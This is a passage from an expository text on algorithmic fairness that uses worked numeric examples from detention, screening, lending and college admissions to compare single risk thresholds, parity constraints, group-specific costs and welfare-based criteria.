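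Courts may find this advice harder to follow. The hospital already had diagnoses and laboratory results to compare with its costs. A court has no record of crimes the police never discovered, and it cannot even observe whether the defendants it detained would have been arrested if released. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) notes that papers on fairness often acknowledge that labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias. It points to methods from economics, statistics and psychology for measuring bias in human decisions, which could help when the label is a decision, such as an arrest or a hire.

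If nobody can correct the label, a constraint might still be better than nothing. It also has a practical advantage over a direct correction in the hiring example, where the company does not need to know how many candidates the manager misjudged because equal opportunity gives the right answer for any number. But the company does need good reason to believe that the groups are equally qualified and that the manager's errors are random. Without such information, a court that adopts a constraint to correct biased arrests is guessing, and the table for the invented population shows how badly a wrong guess can turn out. The court would also be guessing if it kept the single threshold on the assumption that its records were accurate.

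### Beliefs about the data

The computer scientists Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian describe the assumptions behind these choices. They distinguish what an institution wants to know about people, such as a student's potential, from what it observes, such as grades. One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the observations accurately reflect how people compare on what the institution wants to know. Another, "we're all equal", is that groups are essentially alike in this respect, so any large difference between them in the data comes from how institutions collect it.

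The first belief supports treating people alike if they look alike in the data, as a single threshold on recorded risk does, while the second supports demographic parity. Measuring error-rate parity also means treating the recorded outcomes as correct, so ProPublica's criticism of COMPAS relied on the arrest data. Friedler and colleagues argue that no method can be fair under both beliefs, and that designers should state which one they hold.

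Institutions usually adopt one of these beliefs without testing it, but sometimes they can test both, and both can be false. At the hospital, spending did not accurately reflect illness, and the groups were not equally ill. Black patients had an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions and white patients 1.2. Black patients made up 12 percent of the sample and 18 percent of those the commercial algorithm selected. Demographic parity would have cut their share of those selected to 12 percent. Their share should have gone up, because they needed more help than they were already getting, but this was clear only from a better measure of illness.

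"We're all equal" can also express a moral view rather than a factual one. On this reading, the groups may differ, but institutions should treat them as if they did not, because the differences come from circumstances people did not choose, such as the quality of their local school. Mitchell and colleagues similarly distinguish measurement error from what they call societal bias. Even a perfect record of crime would reflect unjust social conditions and contestable decisions about what to make illegal. Correcting the data would therefore not answer someone who objects to using such a record for these reasons.

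## Whose costs and benefits the utility function counts

Even if a court knew exactly who would reoffend, it would still have to weigh the harm of crime against the harm of detention. In medical screening, the same patient bears the burden of the test and gains from early treatment, whereas in pretrial detention, the defendant bears the harm of detention and victims bear the harm of crime.

### Screening and detention

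A diabetes cutoff of 1.5 percent implies that finding a case is worth about 67 times the burden of a test. Anyone who accepts that figure would make the same choice for themselves as the rule does. A patient who finds the test twice as unpleasant has a personal cutoff of 3 percent and can decline the test. The rule matches patients' own choices less closely when an insurer pays.

No cutoff suits every defendant, since nearly all of them would rather go free, whatever their risk. In the invented population, if detainees bear the whole cost of detention, the single threshold's 70 units of utility are a gain of 420 for potential victims minus a loss of 350 for detainees. The utility function therefore weighs one group's gain against another group's loss, and c sets how heavily the loss counts relative to the gain.

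*Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) draws the same distinction between immediate utility, which concerns the effect of decisions on society, and the utility of the people subject to them. A high-risk defendant may benefit from release even if society considers the potential harm too great.

Lending falls between these cases. Defaulting can damage a borrower's credit record, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, so a loan can harm the person who wanted it. Suppose a bank earns 7 on a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default, while the borrower gains 5 by repaying and loses 10 by defaulting. The bank does best by lending to anyone whose probability of repayment is at least 30 percent. Borrowers gain on average only if that probability is at least 67 percent. Counting both parties equally gives a cutoff of 52 percent. All three rules apply one threshold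 to everyone, but under the bank's rule, many borrowers get loans that hurt them on average.

### Different costs for different groups

Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that immediate utility assumes that every violent crime is equally harmful and that detaining any defendant has the same cost, c. They write that relaxing both assumptions would not significantly affect their formal results, and that they keep them because the costs and benefits of detaining a particular individual are hard to estimate. This is a reasonable practical defence, but it is not evidence that the costs are equal.

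If the cost of detaining someone is c(g), where g is their group, the same derivation that gave a single threshold gives each group its own threshold, equal to c(g).

Suppose the cost of detention in the invented population is 0.6 for members of A and still 0.5 for members of B. Detaining one of A's 500 high-risk people then prevents 0.6 crimes at a cost of 0.6, so it doesn't change utility. Detaining B's 200 high-risk people still yields 20 units, the highest possible total. The court reaches that total if it detains those 200, any number of A's 500 and nobody else. The best rule under predictive equality, which detains 159 of the 500, therefore maximizes utility. So do the best rules under demographic parity and equal false negative rates, as well as the original single threshold.

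This tie occurs because many people in A have exactly the same risk. If the cost of detaining them were even slightly above 0.6, the court would release all of them, and A's false positive rate would drop to zero while B's stayed at 10.8 percent. When risk varies smoothly, there are no such ties, and each pair of cutoffs is the best rule for exactly one pair of costs. A court that uses a cutoff of 0.2 for Black defendants and 0.1 for white defendants acts as if detaining a Black defendant costs twice as much.

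Maximizing utility does not by itself favour a single threshold. The single threshold comes from assuming equal costs, and both that assumption and any choice of unequal costs need a defence. A court that cared little about the liberty of people in A could set the cost at 0.25 for A and 0.5 for B. It would then jail 800 people in A instead of 500 while still maximizing its utility function.

Letting costs differ by group does not make every parity rule utility-maximizing. The best rule under error-rate parity detains 248 people in B with a risk of 0.3 and releases 7 with a risk of 0.6. No single cost for B could justify both decisions. Requiring parity also differs from giving each group's costs a fixed weight. If the police started arresting more harmless people in A, A's false positive rate would fall, and predictive equality would require new cutoffs even though the harm of detention had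 not changed.

The costs that a parity rule implies can be an argument against it. Equal diabetes screening, for example, uses risk cutoffs of about 2.2 percent for Asian Americans and 1 percent for white Americans. These cutoffs imply that finding a case is worth about 45 tests in an Asian American and 100 in a white American. It is hard to think of a reason to value the same diagnosis so differently.

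### Reasons for and against group weights

The simplest reason for unequal weights is that detention harms some people more than others. One defendant may lose a job after a week in jail, while another may lose very little. If such losses are more common in one group, detention does more harm on average to members of that group.

This supports different costs for different circumstances more directly than different costs for different groups. Suppose 200 of A's 500 high-risk people look after children, so detaining each of them costs 0.7, while detaining each of the other 300 costs 0.5. A court that used the average cost of 0.58 for everyone in A would detain all 500, gaining 30 units from the people without children and losing 20 from the parents. A court that asked about children would detain only the 300 and gain the full 30 units. It would also treat parents in B the same way as parents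 in A.

When courts cannot find out about individual circumstances, group membership may help predict them. Someone who wants risk scores to include race because it improves predictions has no utility-based reason to ignore race when estimating costs. They may have other reasons, such as a dislike of racial stereotypes, but these may also apply to the risk scores.

Another reason for unequal weights is that a gain may matter more when it goes to someone who has less. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, notes that measures of social welfare typically give more weight to people who are worse off. If a group is worse off on average, he argues, improving its members' welfare should be a priority. Again, this reason applies to some members of the group more than to others, and also to badly off people outside the group.

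Giving extra weight to a group also has less effect on the cutoff than one might expect, because the group's members can be victims of crime as well as defendants. Let w be the weight on the welfare of people in A, compared with 1 for everyone else, and let s be the share of the victims of A's reoffenders who also belong to A. Detaining someone in A with a risk of p then yields p × (sw + 1 − s) and costs wc, so the cutoff is

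wc / (sw + 1 − s).

If none of the victims belong to A, a weight of 1.2 on A's welfare is enough to raise A's cutoff from 0.5 to 0.6. If half of them do, it takes a weight of 1.5, and if 80 percent do, it takes a weight of 6. If more than five sixths do, no weight is large enough. In diabetes screening, a weight on the patient's welfare multiplies both the burden and the benefit, so it does not change the cutoff.

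There is also an objection in principle to giving people extra weight for belonging to A. It violates symmetry, which Heidari and colleagues list among the standard requirements for a measure of social welfare. Symmetry means that the measure depends on how well off people are and not on who they are, so it still allows extra weight for people who are worse off. Someone could reply that a society owes more to a group it has wronged, but that is a claim about compensation for past injustice, which a function of people's present welfare cannot express.

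### The dispute over fair tests in the 1970s

Researchers who studied educational and employment tests had much the same argument half a century ago. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace it to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which led people to ask whether hiring and college admissions tests were discriminatory.

In the 1960s, T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service defined a test as biased against a group if a single formula for predicting success from test scores consistently underestimates how well the group's members will do. She compared SAT scores with college grades at three state-supported schools and found little evidence of such bias. Larger studies later found that SAT scores predicted higher grades for Black students than they went on to get.

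Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test could pass Cleary's standard and still select few people from a group with lower scores. He wanted the number of people selected from each group to be proportional to the number who would succeed. Nancy Cole proposed in 1973 that people who would succeed should have the same chance of selection in every group, a criterion now called equal opportunity. Richard Darlington compared several criteria, including one that amounts to demographic parity.

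If we treat the risks in the invented population as applicants' chances of success, we can use it to show how much these ideas differ. A college has 700 places and fills them with the applicants whose chance of success is 0.6.

| Criterion | What must be equal | Group A | Group B | Places to move from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary | Average prediction error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thorndike | People selected per person who would succeed | 1.22 | 0.77 | 72 |
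| Cole | Share selected, among those who would succeed | 73% | 46% | 103 |
| Demographic parity | Share selected | 50% | 20% | 150 |

Each move replaces someone whose chance of success is 0.6 with someone whose chance is 0.3, so under Cole's criterion, for example, the college loses about 31 of its 420 successful students.

Darlington proved that the criteria conflict by expressing each as a rule for the correlation between group membership and test score. Let a be the correlation between group membership and success, and b the correlation between test score and success. Cleary's criterion requires the correlation between group and score to be a/b, Thorndike's requires a, and demographic parity requires zero. A fourth criterion, under which group membership has no relationship with the score once success is taken into account, requires ab. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the required correlations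 are 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0.1. Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria agree only if the test predicts perfectly (b = 1) or success is unrelated to group (a = 0). Kleinberg and colleagues found the same exceptions 45 years later for calibrated and balanced scores.

Other researchers argued that statistics could not settle the dispute. *The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection* (1973) distinguished bias in a test's content from unfairness in its use, so a college could use a biased test fairly or an unbiased one unfairly. In *Critical Analysis of the Statistical and Ethical Implications of Various Definitions* (1976), Hunter and Schmidt traced the competing definitions to three incompatible ethical positions.

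Alan Gross and Wen-huey Su (1975) and Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick (1976) then treated fair selection as a question of which utilities to use. An institution states how much it values each of four outcomes: selecting someone who succeeds, selecting someone who fails, rejecting someone who would have succeeded, and rejecting someone who would have failed. These values can differ between groups. *An Expected Utility Model for "Optimal" Selection* (Petersen, 1976) gives the best strategy with and without a fixed number of places. *The linear utility model for optimal selection* (Mellenbergh and van der Linden, 1981) derives cutoffs for each group when utility rises steadily with performance instead of jumping at a pass mark.

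Suppose a college gains 1 from each student who succeeds, loses 1 from each student who fails, and has no limit on places. Its cutoff is then a 50 percent chance of success. If it values a success from group B at 2.5, perhaps because few people from that group work in the profession it trains students for, B's cutoff falls to 1/3.5, or about 29 percent. The college would then admit 500 people from B instead of 200.

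Corbett-Davies and colleagues later used almost the same mathematics as the researchers of the 1970s, but derived a single threshold because they put equal costs into the formula. The earlier researchers wanted institutions to consider unequal values, and Hutchinson and Mitchell quote a view from the period that there is "high social utility in equalizing opportunity and reducing disadvantage."

Stating utilities explicitly shows what people disagree about but gives them no reason to agree, and it did not end the dispute over test fairness. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, work on quantitative definitions of fairness seems to have stopped soon after 1976. The definitions conflicted, and researchers had no agreed way to choose between them. Some worried that the definitions distracted from the real problem of finding "some rational basis for providing compensatory treatment for the disadvantaged."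 Others moved to the narrower question of whether people of equal ability from different groups are equally likely to answer a given test item correctly. Cole concluded in 2001 that three decades of research had produced no clear procedure for avoiding unfairness.

### Adding up separate decisions

Mitchell and colleagues identify three assumptions behind the usual ways of evaluating decisions, including the utility functions that lead to a single threshold.

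- Separate: the value of a policy is the sum of the values of individual decisions, and a decision about one person does not affect another person's outcome.
- Symmetric: the same kind of decision has the same value for everyone.
- Simultaneous: the institution evaluates all the decisions together, without considering how people respond over time.

The separateness assumption can fail because refusing a loan to one family member may make it harder for another to repay. The simultaneity assumption can fail if people change their behaviour once they know how likely they are to be searched or arrested.

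Symmetry generalizes the assumption of equal costs. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of two people who could both repay a loan, one who wants it for education and one who wants it for a holiday home. A refusal harms the student much more, but both refusals count equally in a table of false positives and false negatives.

Symmetry also applies to the harm that a decision prevents, so a court that treats a bar fight and a murder alike gives some victims less weight than others. If the crimes one defendant might commit are twice as harmful as average, the court's cutoff for that defendant should be c/2, or 0.25 when c is 0.5.

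Mitchell and colleagues present the single threshold as a possible definition of fairness that is optimal if these assumptions hold and the score is close to the true probability. They do not claim that the assumptions are always wrong, but they treat doubts about whether people can rely on these conditions as a reason to consider fairness criteria that do not depend on the utility function. Such criteria can have the same problem. Error-rate parity, for example, also counts every false positive equally, even if one person loses a weekend and another loses a home.

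Utility functions often leave out some effects. A judge may think about a defendant's health or children, while a risk tool usually includes only arrests and missed court dates. The results also depend on which decisions are compared. Someone likely to miss a court date might need only a text message or help with childcare, but a court that compares only release and detention cannot discover that a cheaper option would do less harm to everyone.

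### The welfare of the people being classified

Hu and Chen found that a stricter parity constraint can leave both groups worse off. They assume that a favourable prediction benefits whoever receives it, and they define a group's welfare as the share of its members who get one.

The analysis uses a support vector machine, which separates favourable from unfavourable cases with a straight boundary. The fairness constraint limits how strongly group membership can be related to people's distance from that boundary. As the limit tightens, the boundary moves gradually, but a person's prediction changes only when the boundary passes them. A slightly stricter limit may therefore make the model fit its data less well without changing anyone's prediction. Tightening the limit slightly more may move the boundary past someone who had a favourable prediction, so that person loses and nobody gains.

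Hu and Chen test this on the Adult income dataset, with women and men as the groups. Tightening the fairness constraint does not steadily raise or lower either group's welfare. In some cases, a stricter constraint leaves at least one group worse off than a looser one would, and neither group better off.

The result is a good reason to check how a constraint affects people before adopting it. It is weaker evidence about parity itself, because the model limits a statistical proxy for parity and minimizes a proxy for the number of errors. A method that worked directly with decisions might avoid some of the losses. The welfare measure is also crude, because it counts a loan that ruins the borrower as a benefit and leaves out effects on the lender and everyone else.

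Hu and Chen also prove that, for any set of predictions, there are weights on individuals that make those predictions the best possible allocation. When a planner divides a limited resource in the best way, one more unit would have the same weighted value for each person. Someone who would gain less from another unit must therefore have a larger weight. Hu and Chen suggest using these implied weights to examine whom a classifier favours.

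For yes-or-no decisions, however, many different weights lead to the same decisions. In the invented population, the single threshold of 0.5 detains exactly the people with a risk of 0.6. A court with a cost of 0.35 for A and 0.55 for B would detain the same people, so the decisions alone do not show that the court values everyone's liberty equally. If each person can have a separate weight, any set of decisions maximizes utility under some set of weights, so calling a rule utility-maximizing is no reason to favour it until someone defends the weights.

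Heidari and colleagues propose a measure that does not require choosing weights for individuals. Like Rawls and Harsanyi, they imagine someone who does not know which position they will occupy, here among the people subject to an algorithm. The measure is the average of b^α, where b is the benefit a person receives and α is between 0 and 1. A lower α means more aversion to risk, and so more concern for people who end up with little.

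One example compares algorithms that each affect five people. An algorithm that gives everyone 0.8 is better than one that gives 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.2, because the total is the same and the distribution is more equal. But an algorithm that gives 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3 is better still, though unequal, because four people gain a good deal and one loses almost nothing. If equality were the only criterion, the algorithm that gives everyone 0.8 would be the best of the three.

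This measure can justify extra weight for a disadvantaged group without breaking the symmetry requirement, because equally badly off people in either group would get the same weight. If b is how well off a person is overall, the weight on a small gain is proportional to b^(α − 1), which is larger when b is lower. With α at 0.5, people in A would count 1.2 times as much as people in B if they were 31 percent worse off. With α at 0.8, a value Heidari and colleagues use in their experiments, they would have to be 60 percent worse off to get the same extra weight.

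The measure is less useful for detention because it counts only the people subject to the decisions. In an experiment with the COMPAS data, Heidari and colleagues set the benefit at 0 for people wrongly denied a favourable prediction, 1 for people with a correct prediction and 1.5 for people wrongly given a favourable one. Welfare is then highest when everyone gets a favourable prediction, which for a court would mean releasing everybody.

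Heidari and colleagues therefore minimize prediction errors while keeping the welfare measure above a chosen level. As they raised that level, the gaps in error rates between racial groups shrank and then disappeared, but at that point everyone received a favourable prediction. Someone who might turn out to be a victim of crime would want the measure to count crime as well. Risk aversion would then give extra weight to the worst outcomes, but these could include both a violent assault and the wrongful loss of liberty, and the person would still have to decide how bad each one is.

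### Fairness and the decision maker's objective

Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, argue that the leading definitions of fairness take the decision maker's goal as given. They distinguish merit, which is whatever the decision maker cares about, from the outcome that matters to the people being judged. For example, an employer cares about productivity while a worker cares about income, and a court cares about reoffending while a defendant cares about time in jail.

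If an employer can predict merit perfectly and hires everyone whose merit exceeds the wage, its decisions satisfy predictive parity when merit is a yes-or-no matter, because everyone it hires from either group has merit. A similar result holds for balance. Under these definitions, maximizing profit is then fair, however unequal the results are.

A court with perfect foresight would detain the 410 people in A and the 260 in B who would reoffend. Predictive parity and error-rate parity would both hold, and utility would rise from 70 to 335 units. Yet 41 percent of A would be in jail, compared with 26 percent of B. Neither criterion would give anyone a reason to ask why reoffending was more common in A, or whether jail was the right response.

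Kasy and Abebe find three faults with these definitions. The definitions justify inequality on the basis of merit. They cover only how the algorithm treats people, so reducing existing inequalities doesn't count in an algorithm's favor. And they compare groups but leave out inequality within them. Kasy illustrates the problem with a company that does not promote two Black employees because its algorithm predicts that they will have children or elderly relatives to care for. If the predictions are right, an economist could testify that the algorithm is unbiased because it maximizes profit.

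Kasy prefers to ask how decisions affect people's welfare. Slightly raising someone's chance of promotion changes profit in proportion to

expected merit − wage,

and changes social welfare in proportion to

the person's welfare weight × the effect of promotion on that person.

Ranking employees by how much they add to profit can give a different order from ranking them by how much a promotion would help them. The employee who adds most to profit may already be well paid, while a colleague who supports several relatives may benefit much more from the promotion. Narayanan (2025) similarly argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people.

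Kasy goes too far when he says that most definitions of fairness encode the decision maker's interests. Demographic parity does not refer to merit, as Kasy and Abebe acknowledge. Error-rate parity does, but it works against the court's interests in the invented population, where it reduces the court's utility from 70 to 20 units. Kasy replies that these conflicts vanish when decisions come close to maximizing profit. This is true if the standard is the profit an employer could make with perfect foresight, but perfect prediction is already an exception to the impossibility theorems.

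The criticism applies more strongly to a single threshold that maximizes profit than to one that maximizes immediate utility. A bank can maximize profit while ignoring the harm a default does to the borrower. Immediate utility includes the harm to defendants through c, but gives it the same weight whether the defendant is rich or poor. To follow Kasy's approach, a court would need to know how detention affects each defendant's income, health and family, and how much more those effects matter for people who are already badly off.

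## Scarce places, effects on others and long-run effects

The fourth premise of the welfare argument is that effects outside the single decision make no important difference. College admissions are a hard case for that premise because admitting one applicant means rejecting another.

### A college with too few places

Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated a college that can admit 250,000 applicants. A third of the applicants belong to a group with fewer educational opportunities. Better schooling improves an applicant's preparation, and schooling and preparation both raise the test score. The admissions committee sees only each applicant's race and test score, and uses them to estimate the applicant's chance of graduating if admitted. Its members all want a better-prepared class and more students from the disadvantaged group, but disagree about how much of one to give up for the other.

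Proposition 15 in the same paper states that every efficient policy for such a committee has a cutoff in each group, and that these cutoffs may differ. Suppose the college admits one applicant and rejects a better-prepared one from the same group. Swapping the two would improve the class's preparation without changing its composition, so every member would approve. An efficient policy must therefore admit the best-prepared applicants from each group. The proof assumes that members rank applicants within each group in the same order and agree on whom they would admit if there were room for everyone, but they may disagree on comparisons between groups.

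Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, used a simple utility function for an applicant:

chance of graduating if admitted + λ × (1 if the applicant is from the underrepresented group, otherwise 0).

The constant λ is the value of admitting one more student from the underrepresented group, measured in graduates. To maximize this utility, a college adds λ to the chance of graduating for applicants from that group and applies one cutoff to everyone's total, so the required chance of graduating is lower by λ for the group. If λ is zero, everyone faces the same cutoff on the chance of graduating. Scarcity alone therefore doesn't justify separate cutoffs, but it does when combined with a preference about the makeup of the class. An American college can't openly use racial cutoffs, because in 2023 the Supreme Court barred the explicit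 consideration of race in admissions.

### Criteria that reduce both preparation and diversity

The main theorem about admissions, Theorem 17, covers three criteria that refer to what would have happened under a different decision or to a person of a different race:

- Counterfactual equalized odds: among applicants who would graduate if admitted, the college admits the same share of each group, and it does the same among applicants who would not.
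- Conditional principal fairness: admission rates are equal across groups among applicants who match on certain features, on whether they would graduate if admitted, and on whether they would graduate if rejected.
- Path-specific fairness: applicants would have the same chance of admission if their race had been different and had affected the decision only through specified routes, such as schooling and test scores.

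For almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies one of these criteria is strongly Pareto dominated, meaning that every committee member would prefer the same alternative policy. "Almost every" means the same here as in the theorem about single cutoffs.

The proof for counterfactual equalized odds relies on there being more conditions than cutoffs. With two groups, an efficient policy has two cutoffs. Filling the available places makes one cutoff depend on the other, and requiring equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate then fixes both. The criterion also requires equal rates among applicants who would not graduate, but neither cutoff can still be adjusted to meet this requirement. Both requirements could hold by coincidence, but a slight change in the applicants would break one of them. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary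 equalized odds.

The theorem does not hold for demographic parity, equal false positive rates or counterfactual predictive parity, because each adds only one condition. An efficient policy can sometimes satisfy one of these criteria. Counterfactual predictive parity requires that, among rejected applicants, the same share of each group would have graduated if admitted.

The invented population can illustrate both the theorem and its exceptions. Suppose a college has 700 places, each person's risk now represents their chance of graduating if admitted, and B is the underrepresented group.

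| Policy | Students from B | Expected graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Admit those most likely to graduate | 200 | 420 |
| Equal false positive rates | 342 | 377 |
| Demographic parity | 350 | 375 |
| Admit everyone in B with a chance of at least 0.3 | 500 | 330 |
| Counterfactual predictive parity | 133 | 400 |
| Counterfactual equalized odds | 328 | 365 |
| Give everyone the same chance of admission | 350 | 235 |

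The first four policies are efficient, since the college cannot get more graduates without admitting fewer students from B. The other three are dominated. Demographic parity, for example, produces more graduates and admits more students from B than the best policy under counterfactual equalized odds. Under that criterion, the college rejects about 56 of B's 200 strongest applicants and admits about 185 weaker ones from B. It does this because, if it took only the strongest, it would admit too few future dropouts from B to match the rate in A.

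Counterfactual predictive parity hurts the group the college wants to help. Under the first policy, 22 percent of the rejected applicants in A would have graduated, compared with 17.5 percent in B. To close this gap, the college has to reject some of B's strongest applicants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that policies satisfying this criterion are always dominated in one common model of admissions, where the underrepresented group has a lower average chance of graduating.

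The last policy in the table is a lottery, the only kind of policy that satisfies the strictest form of path-specific fairness in the simulation. For the applicant with the highest chance of admission, the criterion requires that chance to equal the average chance among the people the applicant might have been with a different race. None of those chances can be higher than the applicant's own, so they must all equal it. If a change of race could have led to any test score, everyone must have the same chance. The result depends on this condition, because if race changed every score by the same amount, the college could satisfy the criterion by setting the cutoffs for different races that far apart.

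The table also shows how the value of admitting one applicant can depend on the rest of the class. A member with a constant λ below 0.3 prefers the first policy, and one with a λ between 0.3 and 0.5 prefers the fourth. A member would prefer demographic parity if they valued another student from B at more than 0.3 graduates until B had half the places, and at less than 0.3 after that. Students may also affect each other directly. Nilforoshan and colleagues mention that a diverse class might help its members graduate, but they leave such effects out of the model.

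### Using a criterion to settle a dispute about utility

People who disagree about utility could use a fairness criterion to choose a policy. Corbett-Davies and colleagues reply that the criteria typically lead to a policy that everyone in the dispute thinks is worse than some alternative. This objection is strong against the three criteria in Theorem 17, but weaker against demographic parity and equal false positive rates, which can identify one efficient policy among many. In the table, both produce a compromise between members who would give B 200 places and members who would give it 500.

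They use the hospital data to argue against such compromises, because equal rates can conflict with a programme's purpose. They considered enrolling about 1,000 patients, or 2 percent, in extra care. When they chose the patients most likely to have high medical costs, 758 of those enrolled did have high costs and 205 were Black. Equalizing the false negative rates reduced these numbers to 747 and 113. Black patients were more likely to have high costs, so the programme already reached a larger share of high-cost Black patients than of other high-cost patients, and equalizing the rates required a higher threshold for Black patients. Equal false positive rates and demographic parity also reduced the number of Black patients enrolled.

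Among women aged 25 to 34, Black patients were less likely to have high costs, and all three criteria increased their enrolment. In that case the criteria might produce a reasonable compromise, but Corbett-Davies and colleagues see no reason to prefer it to other efficient policies. A committee that could not agree might still want a simple rule that nobody could adjust to suit themselves. The researchers do not refute this argument, but the committee would have to check that the rule did not make everyone's aims harder to achieve.

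Their reply also depends on which utility functions they allow. A committee member might want to increase the total number of graduates, including those from other colleges. In the simulation, admission raises a very well-prepared applicant's chance of graduating from 92 percent elsewhere to 95 percent, and a less prepared applicant's chance from 38 to 50 percent. This member would give the place to the less prepared applicant, who gains 12 points rather than 3, even if both applicants came from the same group.

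A committee of only such members could rank applicants by how much admission helps them, and the theorem would apply to that ranking. But members of a mixed committee would disagree about applicants from the same group, so efficient policies might not have a cutoff in each group, and the proof that everyone prefers another policy would no longer work. The proof also fails if a member objects to a more diverse class or values a fairness criterion for its own sake, though a member with either aim still has to defend it.

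Based on the hospital data, the first kind of disagreement seems to matter in practice. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated how much each patient's health would improve with enrolment, and found that this benefit was almost unrelated to the patient's number of chronic conditions (a correlation of 0.05). The estimates come from a simple regression and are only suggestive, but they cast doubt on the hospital's assumption that the sickest patients benefit most.

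### Burdens on communities

Detention affects more people than the defendant and any potential victims. In *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (2019), the law professor Aziz Huq argues that a criminal justice algorithm should be judged by its long-term effects on racial stratification, including the net burden it places on a racial minority. A net burden takes benefits into account, which matters because the same community may also gain the most from less crime.

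Harm to the community can justify different cutoffs even if the court gives everyone's welfare the same weight. Suppose losing a few people to detention does a community little harm but losing many does a great deal. In the invented population, let the nth detention from a group of 1,000 add harm equivalent to 0.3 × n/1,000 crimes to the usual c of 0.5. The formula is the same for both groups.

The value of detaining one person now depends on how many of their neighbours are already in jail. Detaining someone with a risk of 0.6 was previously worth 0.1 units. In A, the extra harm reaches 0.1 at the 333rd detention, so the court should detain only 333 of the 500 high-risk people there. It should still detain all 200 in B, where the extra harm never exceeds 0.06. This yields about 31 units, compared with 26 for the single threshold and 28 for demographic parity.

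This conclusion depends on how fast the burden grows. If the 0.3 in the formula were below 0.2, the court should still detain all 500. The calculation also doesn't support parity in general, since the best policy still detains a larger share of A than of B. A court would need evidence about the harm to each community, and race might be a poor way to identify the communities that suffer most.

The same problem arises in medicine when a disease is infectious. Screening or vaccinating one person can protect others, so the value of a policy is more than the sum of its benefits to the people treated. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that people often disagree about such policies. Their formal model assumes that the decision about one person does not affect anyone else's outcome.

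### Loans that change credit scores

Some long-run effects move the threshold but keep it the same for every group. If each detention caused e extra crimes after release, perhaps because people lost their jobs, the cutoff would rise from c to c + e. In the invented population, an e of 0.1 would cancel the gain of 70 units. Other long-run effects differ between groups and can make a parity constraint helpful or harmful.

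In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) studied such effects in a model of lending. A borrower's credit score rises after a repayment and falls after a default. The model adds up the expected changes to calculate how one round of lending affects a group's average score. It assumes that a rejected applicant's score stays the same on average.

In a hypothetical disadvantaged group of 1,000 people, 200 have a 90 percent chance of repaying a loan, 300 have a 70 percent chance, and 500 have a 40 percent chance. The bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it lends only to people with at least an 80 percent chance of repaying. A repayment adds 50 points to a borrower's score, and a default removes 100. The expected score changes from a loan are +35, +5 and −40 points for the three subgroups, respectively.

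Suppose 80 percent of the other group's members have a 90 percent chance of repaying and the rest have a 40 percent chance. Demographic parity requires the bank to approve both groups at the same rate, and the most profitable rate depends on the groups' relative sizes.

| Size of the other group | Approval rate under demographic parity | Average score change in the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
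| Smaller than the disadvantaged group | 20% | +7 |
| One to four times as large | 50% | +8.5 |
| More than four times as large | 80% | −3.5 |

Without the parity constraint, the bank would approve 20 percent of the disadvantaged group, and the group's average score would rise by 7 points. Parity adds 1.5 points if the other group is moderately larger. If the other group is much larger, the bank prefers making many bad loans to the disadvantaged group over giving up good loans to the other group, and those bad loans damage the borrowers' credit.

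Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each raise or lower a disadvantaged group's average score. In some cases parity lowers the score and equal opportunity raises it, and in others the reverse is true. Equal opportunity can also make a bank lend to fewer people in the disadvantaged group than it would without the constraint. This happens when the unconstrained bank approves a smaller share of the disadvantaged group than of the other group, but a larger share of the disadvantaged group's creditworthy members.

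They also prove that maximizing profit does not lower either group's average score if every profitable loan is expected to raise the borrower's score. That condition is plausible when a bank risks the whole loan to earn a little interest. It can fail when a bank earns a lot on each repaid loan, because the bank can then profit from lending to people whose scores will probably fall.

Parity is more likely to help when the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, because the bank then lends too little to begin with. The bank could instead aim directly at raising the group's average score while limiting its own loss of profit. In the example, it would lend to everyone in the group with at least a 70 percent chance of repaying. The average would rise by 8.5 points whatever the size of the other group, at a cost to the bank of 150 units. Like the parity rule, this policy may use different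 cutoffs for different groups, but it bases them on an estimate of how loans affect people.

### Decisions repeated over many rounds

Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, considered what happens when an institution makes such decisions repeatedly and people's qualifications change in response. Let α be the share of a group that is qualified, for example able to repay a loan. If a share g₀ of the unqualified become qualified in the next round and a share g₁ of the qualified remain so, the next value of α is

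g₀(1 − α) + g₁α.

If g₀ and g₁ stay constant, α settles at g₀/(g₀ + 1 − g₁). With g₀ at 10 percent and g₁ at 90 percent, half the group is qualified in the long run. In the full model, both rates depend on whom the institution accepts. Acceptance might give people resources that help them become qualified, which Zhang and colleagues call the "leg-up" effect. If this raised g₀ to 15 percent, the long-run share would be 60 percent. Acceptance might also reduce motivation. If that lowered g₁ to 85 percent while g₀ stayed at 10 percent, the share would be 40 percent.

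Suppose equally qualified people in the two groups have the same distribution of scores, but the groups differ in how easily their members become or stay qualified. Under the theorem's conditions, both demographic parity and equal opportunity then narrow the long-run gap in qualifications if the leg-up effect is stronger, and widen it if the loss of motivation is stronger. The disadvantaged group does not overtake the other in either case. If the groups would have become equally qualified without a constraint, but their scores reflect qualifications differently, either constraint makes the groups unequally qualified.

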